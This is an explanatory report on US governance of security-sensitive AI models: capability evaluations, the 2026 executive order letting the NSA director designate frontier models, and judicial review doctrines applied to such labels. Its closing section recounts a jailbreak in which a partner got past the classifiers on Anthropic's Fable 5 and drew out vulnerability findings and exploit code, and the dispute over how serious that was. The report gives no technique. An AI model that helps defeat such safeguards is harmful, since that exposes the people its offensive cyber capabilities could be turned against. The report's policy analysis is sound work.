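# Who decides which AI capabilities are security-sensitive, and how courts and regulators review the decision

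## Security labels, the bodies that issue them, and the ways courts review them

A security label is a decision by a government or company that something is too sensitive for unrestricted use. Governments have labelled documents and exports this way for decades. Both governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence models now label those models, mostly based on technical tests of what the models can do. Experts often dispute those tests, and officials sometimes keep them secret.

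In a typical dispute, officials test a new model and conclude that it can break into a company's network without human help. The developer replies that the test was unrealistic, or that its safeguards (the measures that stop users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities) would block any such use. Someone then has to decide whether customers may have the model. This became a practical problem in the United States in 2026, when the Trump administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggested in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Congress might want to examine that step.

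### What a label can attach to

The oldest security labels are those on documents. American presidents have set up the classification system by executive order and left agency heads to run it. Once an agency classifies a document, only people with a security clearance may read it, and the agency decides who gets a clearance.

Security labels on technology come mainly from the US Commerce Department, which decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need an export licence. It can also notify a single company that it now needs a licence, through what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so a label can restrict what a company shares with its own foreign engineers.

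Labels on individual models are new. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding, using classified benchmarks, which models' cyber capabilities make them "covered frontier models". Developers who voluntarily join the scheme give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that one official both sets the threshold and applies it. In the European Union, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which triggers binding duties.

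A government can also label a supplier a supply-chain risk, which shuts the company out of government systems or contracts. The label does not require a finding about what a particular model can do. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, which challenged the decision in two courts.

Finally, developers label their models' capability levels under their own safety policies, as OpenAI did when it rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. The developer decides what restrictions follow. A court ordinarily has nothing to review, because no public body has acted.

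Officials may also assess a capability without labelling it. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US cyber agencies announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, as The Paypers reported in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

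### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do by having it attempt a task several times and counting the successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a task called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

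Three successes in ten attempts is a hard result to interpret. With so few attempts, a second team could run ten more and see one success or five without anyone having made a mistake. An attacker also needs only one success, and if the attempts are independent, five tries at 30% each give about an 83% chance that at least one works. The developer can therefore fairly say that the model fails most of the time, while the agency can fairly say that it is likely to get in over several tries.

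Results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's best performance. One developer's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces in part, lists fine-tuning (further training on the task), better prompts, several copies of the model working together, and extra tools as methods. It ties this effort to the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers noted that the developer had not stated what resources it assumed, and two careful testers could easily make different assumptions.

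The computing budget for a test can by itself change whether a model gets a security label. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon" for cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes with 80% reliability. When AISI raised the allowance per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), the estimated horizon for the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to its *More compute, more capability*. If an agency labelled models with horizons above eight hours, a model could be cleared at the smaller allowance and labelled at the larger one, even with the same tasks and no testing errors. AISI considers a score only a lower bound if performance is still rising when the tester stops the run.

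Tests can also be too easy to show a model's limits. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, which take a person 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how fast their reliability would fall on longer work. In a post quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI warned that "no single benchmark result should be read as a precise measure of AI capability."

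Test results also depend on the conditions. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get out of the model, while a test with them off measures what the model offers someone who has found a jailbreak (a way around its safeguards) or stolen its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which are enough to run it). Both are sensible things to measure, but if a law refers only to what a model "can do", a court may have to decide which one it means.

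### The stages of review

A developer that wants to challenge a label in an American court must first persuade the court that it may hear the case. Most challenges to federal agencies are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how agencies act and how courts review them. As the Georgetown law professor Laura Donohue (2026) explains in *The National Security Administrative State*, Congress exempted some military activity from the Act, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that it does not cover the President. Courts can review whether a President's own act is constitutional, but they cannot review it for abuse of discretion under the APA. A court that could review a finding by the Commerce Secretary under the APA might therefore have to leave the same finding alone if the power, and the final decision, belonged to the President. The developer must also challenge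 a decision that has legal consequences, and a label issued under a voluntary scheme may have none. Trump's Executive Order 14409 also includes a clause that prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government.

Courts can still review national security decisions, though. Donohue points to hundreds of national security cases involving the Administrative Procedure Act. In one of them, a federal court in Oregon held in 2014 that the procedure for contesting placement on the No Fly List violated the Act, and the government changed the procedure.

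A court usually reads only the administrative record, the material the agency had when it decided. It looks further only on a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", a high bar described in *The Limits of Deference* (Kendall McPherson, 2026). This matters when a challenger suspects that the official reason is not the real one. Security cases also involve ex parte evidence, which the court sees but the challenger does not. When the Secretary of State designates a foreign terrorist organisation, for example, Congress allows the court to look for support in both the record and classified information that the government submits. Such secrecy would seriously handicap an AI developer that wanted to dispute a bad test score, because it could not rerun tasks it was not allowed to see.

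The court then applies a standard of review, which fixes how much weight the agency's judgment gets:

- In de novo review, the court decides the question afresh, as if nobody had decided it before.
- In substantial-evidence review, the court asks whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's finding on the record, even if the judge would have found otherwise.
- In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and explained its decision rationally. An agency fails if, among other things, it ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that runs counter to its own evidence.

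Suppose a statute lets an agency restrict any model "capable of disabling critical infrastructure". The agency restricts a model that took over a simulated electricity company's network in three of ten attempts, with safeguards off and no defenders present. The developer had submitted its own tests, in which the model failed all forty attempts against a defended copy of the same network, but the agency's decision doesn't mention them.

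A judge deciding de novo hears both sides' experts and may well find the defended network more realistic and lift the label. Under the substantial-evidence standard, the same judge probably upholds the label because a reasonable person could rely on three complete takeovers. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, she sets it aside because the agency did not address the forty attempts. But the agency can then explain that many real networks also lack competent defenders and issue the same label again.

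A court looking for substantial evidence must read the whole record, including evidence against the agency's position. The APA itself applies that test only to findings in formal proceedings, and Congress can choose a different standard for a particular kind of label.

A court can set aside a label it finds unlawful, and it can suspend a label before final judgment through a stay or a preliminary injunction. For a product that will be obsolete within a year, this interim relief may matter more than the judgment. McPherson gives a recent example from outside AI. In December 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on five offshore wind projects for "reasons of national security", and the challengers complained that it had pointed only to classified information. Judges granted preliminary injunctions for all five, and by May 2026 every project was moving ahead.

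### Two Supreme Court rulings and three kinds of judgment

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the case government lawyers cite most readily in this area, the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employees, could not review the substance of a security clearance decision. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy facility in Washington state that repaired Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of past convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and a history of drinking problems. He lost his job and appealed to the Board. The Board could check whether the Navy had in fact denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, and whether it could have moved him to a nonsensitive post.

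Justice Blackmun gave two reasons that carry over to other security labels. First, a clearance decision is a prediction about what a person might do under pressure, and he thought an outside body without expertise could not judge such a prediction or settle "what constitutes an acceptable margin of error in assessing the potential risk". Second, officials may grant a clearance only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so doubtful cases should end in denial. The Board, however, had to ask whether the evidence more likely than not supported the agency, and applying that test to clearances would have reversed the rule's preference for denial.

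Justice White, in dissent with two colleagues, answered that the Board could inspect classified documents in private, that courts had reviewed clearance denials before without documented harm, and that Congress had already given agencies a separate route for security dismissals, with a hearing inside the agency. How much *Egan* decided is still disputed. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress wrote in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) that officials cite it for broad and even unchecked presidential power, although it began as a dispute over what Congress intended in a civil-service statute. *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, in the Yale Law Journal, interprets the case similarly. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that courts hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which leaves Congress free to order review. Lower courts have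 nonetheless extended the reasoning. In *Ronnie Foote v. Ernest Moniz*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounted a 1999 case in which it had refused to review clearance decisions even though the rejected applicants were suing under the employment-discrimination statute.

The other ruling favours more review. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a fisheries rule, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which for forty years had required courts to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute even where they would have read it differently. Courts must now use their own judgment on whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority. The government had argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. Chief Justice Roberts replied that courts can handle technical statutes with the help of the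 agency's views, which may be especially informative where they rest on facts within the agency's expertise.

After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on findings of fact and on policy. When Congress gives an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to regulate where "appropriate", courts still determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

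A security label usually contains three judgments, and courts treat them differently. Under the invented statute, whether "capable" includes a model with its safeguards switched off is a question of what the statute means, and after *Loper Bright* the court decides it for itself. Whether the model really took over the network three times is a question of fact, and courts give the agency considerable leeway on it. Lawyers were giving clients the same advice soon after the ruling. *After Chevron* (2024), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described agencies' legal conclusions as generally easier to challenge than their factual ones. Courts defer most on whether anybody will defeat the safeguards and use the model against a real power grid, because that is a forecast of danger.

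Both sides have an interest in how a judge classifies the dispute, so government lawyers will present as much of it as possible as forecasting, and the developer's lawyers will keep returning to the statute's wording. The boundary between law and fact is also unclear. Roberts acknowledged that in the 1940s the Court sometimes deferred to agencies on how a broad statutory term applied to particular facts, as when it accepted a labour board's view that newsboys were "employees", and sometimes refused to defer in seemingly similar cases.

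It is also unclear how well *Egan* applies to AI capabilities. Blackmun's argument depended on how hard it is to predict one person's conduct, a judgment nobody can rerun, while another laboratory can rerun a capability evaluation if it has the model and the tasks. The case for deference is therefore weaker for a test score than for the forecast that officials base on it. If the benchmark is classified, this check is mostly unavailable, because the court will have one score and no independent score to compare it with.

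## The 2026 executive order that lets the NSA director designate frontier models

Before President Trump gave the NSA its role in judging AI models, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May 2026 over who should test them, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The plans circulating then favoured the intelligence agencies. Trump called off a signing ceremony that month, hours before it was due to start, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The draft he rejected provided for a 90-day preview of new models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, while the order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period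 would let American developers comply without delaying releases.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). The departments had to consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the President's science and technology assistant, and the Commerce Department through its standards institute, NIST.

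The benchmarking process must measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order does not define, and the departments must set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Federal Register text then reads, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". "Such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold or the decision about a particular model. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, reads it as the latter, as do Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Federation of American Scientists evidently took it to mean both, since it complained that one official sets and applies the threshold.

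Under either reading, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant and the CISA director, and other War Department officials as appropriate. Commerce is not on this second list, so it helps design the test but has no guaranteed say in the result.

Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own score. The order also sets no deadline for giving the developer an answer.

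Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered model early. Under the order's text, the government's 30 days of access run up to the model's release to those partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. Section 3 does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

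The label can also widen access to a model. Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and similar bodies obtain covered frontier models for defence, where appropriate. The government may therefore want defenders to have a model because of the same capabilities that make it dangerous in an attacker's hands.

### Whether a voluntary scheme can produce a binding label

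Section 3 attaches no penalty or licence requirement to the label. Mayer Brown, another law firm, says the designation is used for the purposes of the voluntary framework. In a post that Breaking Defense quoted, Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can decline the program but not the label.

Koopman is clearly right about models already on the market, because the NSA can test those as any customer could. His argument is weaker for unreleased models, which the agency cannot test unless the developer hands them over. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the order does not address how the government might obtain a model whose developer declines to take part. The firm adds that the President keeps powers to demand information from companies. The Biden administration used one of them, the Defense Production Act, to make model developers report to Commerce.

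Designation could lead to binding restrictions through export controls. The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing covers only "this section", so it leaves Commerce's export powers untouched, and WSGR Data Advisor considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for such controls. Commerce could then rely on the NSA director's finding, which a court would be reluctant to overrule.

The government can also put pressure on developers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this an implicit threat to every other developer and the framework voluntary in name only. The Center is a progressive think tank, but the right has made the same argument. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026)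 describes the order as an involuntary licensing regime and adds that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company has to do to get a licence. The Center's article concedes that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

These critics have good evidence that the administration can hold back a model, but that evidence doesn't show what a designation does. The framework did not exist in June, when Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to a White House request. A designation might make either step easier by supplying an official finding in advance, but no public case yet shows this.

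### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch in late June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

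The request grew out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to reporting by The Information that The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called its chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Three weeks after Trump gave the NSA director the power to designate models, the officials reportedly deciding on this one worked in the White House and at Commerce. Gold found that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

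OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it in its 26 June announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. The company wrote that it did not want such an arrangement to become "the long-term default", and argued that the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

OpenAI's public account also differed from Altman's private one. The announcement described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI was notifying the government, but Altman wrote in his memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the Center for American Progress cites that report as proof that government approval had become normal practice.

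A court would have had very little to review in those twelve days. OpenAI itself limited the release, no agency issued an order, and no official is known to have invoked a statute or threatened a penalty. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets a company challenge only "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if the agency has finished deciding and the action fixes rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A request that the company is free to refuse fails the second condition. There would probably be no administrative record either, so a judge could not check what officials knew about the model or why they chose those partners.

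A developer could argue that the request was a threat. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech. To rely on that ruling, OpenAI would have had to show that releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled, and that officials had coerced it. Its best evidence of coercion would have been the export controls imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI would also have been suing the officials whose approval it was waiting for, and the restriction would likely have ended before the first hearing.

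### What followed the 1 August deadline

A White House official told Semafor that the departments finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 3 August the White House said the framework was final, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies on 4 August.

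That day the White House told major developers that the testing scheme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency was in extensive talks with developers. He did not name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) concluded that his remarks did not establish that the scheme was fully running.

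The clearest public sign of use came from a developer. In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October the framework was still unpublished, as Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent voices.)

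By early December 2026 the public still did not know:

- what the threshold is. A finished framework implies that the departments have set one, but they have not published it.
- whether the NSA director has designated any model. That Astra went in for review does not reveal whether it came out with the label.
- which developers take part, and what the reviews found. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose this.
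- how officials choose trusted partners. In early August, De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100, with no published criteria for joining them.
- when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when they run out.
- whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, one of the questions Conner raised. If it does, it could cut off Britain's AISI, whose published results are among the few that outsiders can compare with an official American finding.

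One American source of such comparisons may already have stopped publishing them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been publishing its own tests of frontier models, but soon after the order, officials reportedly told it to stop. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised those reports with the administration.

The secrecy also affects developers unequally. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview given to large companies, and that a coalition of left- and right-leaning groups wanted the framework published. A company that was not briefed has to decide whether to join the scheme without seeing the terms its larger competitors have read.

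### The NSA as the judge of capability

The strongest argument for the NSA's role is that it can run tests that hardly anyone else can. In June an official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and that the model identified vulnerabilities within hours (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit the flaws in that time. Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and he attributed this more alarming account to the NSA's director. The difference between the two accounts is a good reason for someone outside the agency to review the underlying results.

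Because the NSA spies on foreign networks and defends American ones, it should know what attackers can already do. It can then judge whether a model would add to those capabilities, which a raw benchmark score does not show. Some of the secrecy also has a sound purpose. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order at length but accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

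Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the lack of formal rules at a security conference in August, saying a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through its process. He wants a flexible structure in which the government and companies exchange information.

De Mooy has a good answer to both points. For decades, export-control rules have listed the technical thresholds that trigger them, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. The NSA could likewise publish its standard of proof and the kinds of capability that lead to a designation, while keeping the test tasks secret. It could revise a published list as often as it revises the secret one.

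Because the NSA's process does not include public rulemaking, it also leaves courts without a record of public comments and the agency's responses. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers the serious ones, and judges later read that exchange to see whether the agency considered the evidence against its proposal. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role and leaves freedom-of-information requesters with nothing to obtain.

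The NSA also benefits when its director designates a model, because designation opens the way to 30 days of early access. Kosiba said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and would take advantage of it. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency already uses Mythos experimentally, both to test American military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

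The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for designation. Theo Bearman, one of the researchers quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, wanted the determination to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the automation of AI research. O'Brien worried about models that a company keeps for internal use, since developers deploy their most capable systems internally first and never release some of them. Bearman also noted that the order gives independent evaluators no apparent role.

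The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded, whereas a developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model after release or switch it off. The administration wants American open models to become the world's preferred choice, which may explain the exclusion. It is unclear whether the NSA director could still designate an open-weight model, because the order's benchmarking clause refers to AI models in general.

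### What a developer could challenge

A developer notified that the NSA director has designated its model might sue because it thinks the test was flawed. The rule that keeps the President's own acts outside the Administrative Procedure Act should not block the suit, because the decision belongs to an agency official. The director's determination also looks like the end of a decision-making process. The second condition in *Bennett* is again the difficulty, because the label by itself neither obliges the developer to do anything nor takes away any right.

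The developer's best reply would be to cite *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). The Corps had determined that a company's land contained waters protected by federal law. The determination did not order the company to do anything, but the Supreme Court held that it was final agency action because the opposite finding would have protected the company from government enforcement suits for five years. A developer would need to find a comparable legal effect, such as a contract rule or a licensing policy that depended on the designation. Lost customers or a worried board would probably not be enough.

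If the suit got past that point, the developer would struggle to identify a rule the director had broken. *Loper Bright* would help little, because Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws, not a particular statute that a court could interpret. "Advanced cyber capabilities" is the President's phrase, and it has no definition for a judge to apply. The developer could still dispute the test result and the forecast of danger, but the evidence on both would be classified. WSGR Data Advisor concluded that participating developers would have limited ability to challenge a determination.

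On the public record, there is no final agency action under section 3 to challenge. That would change if another agency based a binding action on a designation. The developer would sue over that action, and the government would use the classified finding as evidence.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "self-policing". The companies agreed to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical dangers, to keep an internal team that checks those controls, and to accept outside audits and evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord covers more kinds of danger than the NSA's benchmark, but the companies choose their own controls, and Crowell & Moring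 mentions no change to the NSA director's power to designate models.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body that is to coordinate federal policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The Force could recommend a different decision-maker. For now, the agencies named in the June order still assess the risks. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA jointly assessed the threat to cryptography.

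## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Unlike the White House's request to OpenAI, Commerce's June 2026 restriction on Anthropic was legally binding. It covered two versions of one model, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

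### From launch to withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Britain's AISI lost access while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos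 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for some users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

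Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the letter contained no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms remain undisclosed. Anthropic separately announced that it would give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, share information about jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for joint research and help write a common industry standard.

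In September, Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this because they don't know exactly what he asked for.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser and co-chair of the President's science and technology council. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration acted "reluctantly". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also rejected Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor,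 saying it enabled the operation of a cyberweapon.

The partner was Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Semafor reported that the White House was also motivated by a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which Tom's Hardware covered too. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion would at least explain why Lutnick restricted both models, since a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is not by itself a reason to take Mythos 5 away from organisations that Anthropic had trusted to use it with fewer safeguards.

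Anthropic's account changed somewhat as it learned more. On the night of the shutdown, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described a demonstration that had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. By 30 June Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report with officials, and it added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

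Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic published neither its prompts nor its success rates, and a finding is easier to reproduce when the tester already knows what to look for.

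Anthropic also judged the jailbreak by what the model had produced, while Sacks judged it by the capabilities behind the safeguards. On those capabilities, Anthropic said that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak got into that margin without reaching the dangerous requests beyond it. Trying the same bypass on much more serious tasks would test this claim, but neither side has published such a test.

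Outside researchers mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that they involved defensive security work, not mass exploitation. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse course, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris' opinion is the most useful because she had read the findings. Many of the signatories probably had not, and they had just lost a tool they wanted for defensive work.

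Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and found both "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published that opinion. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said the function belonged to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI therefore supposedly assessed the risks behind the order, yet reportedly thought the original safeguards were excellent. Both could be true, since very good safeguards may still be inadequate for a model this capable, but no official has given that explanation.

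The government never published Amazon's report, any risk assessment, CAISI's results or evidence that a Chinese group had used Mythos. It also did not publish the 12 June letter, whose wording is public only because reporters obtained copies. Members of Congress who wrote to Commerce on 18 June had to rely on "publicly available accounts" and talks with experts (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

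Anthropic argued that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action, and it proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort a real attack would take with it and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on what it adds to existing tools. The companies that drafted the standard would have jailbreaks of their own models scored on it, which is a reason for someone else to do the scoring.

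### The two powers Lutnick cited

Commerce usually restricts an export by amending its regulations. An "is informed" letter is quicker because it is private and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter needs no sign-off from them.

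Lutnick's first legal ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (15 C.F.R.). It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" of a controlled item when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in a listed country such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis, but found it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

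Commerce can answer that a restriction limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade, because an intelligence officer can sign up through a front company in a friendly country and Anthropic admitted that it couldn't tell users' nationalities apart. But the clause refers to specific exports, and a rule that also covers a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's headquarters is very general.

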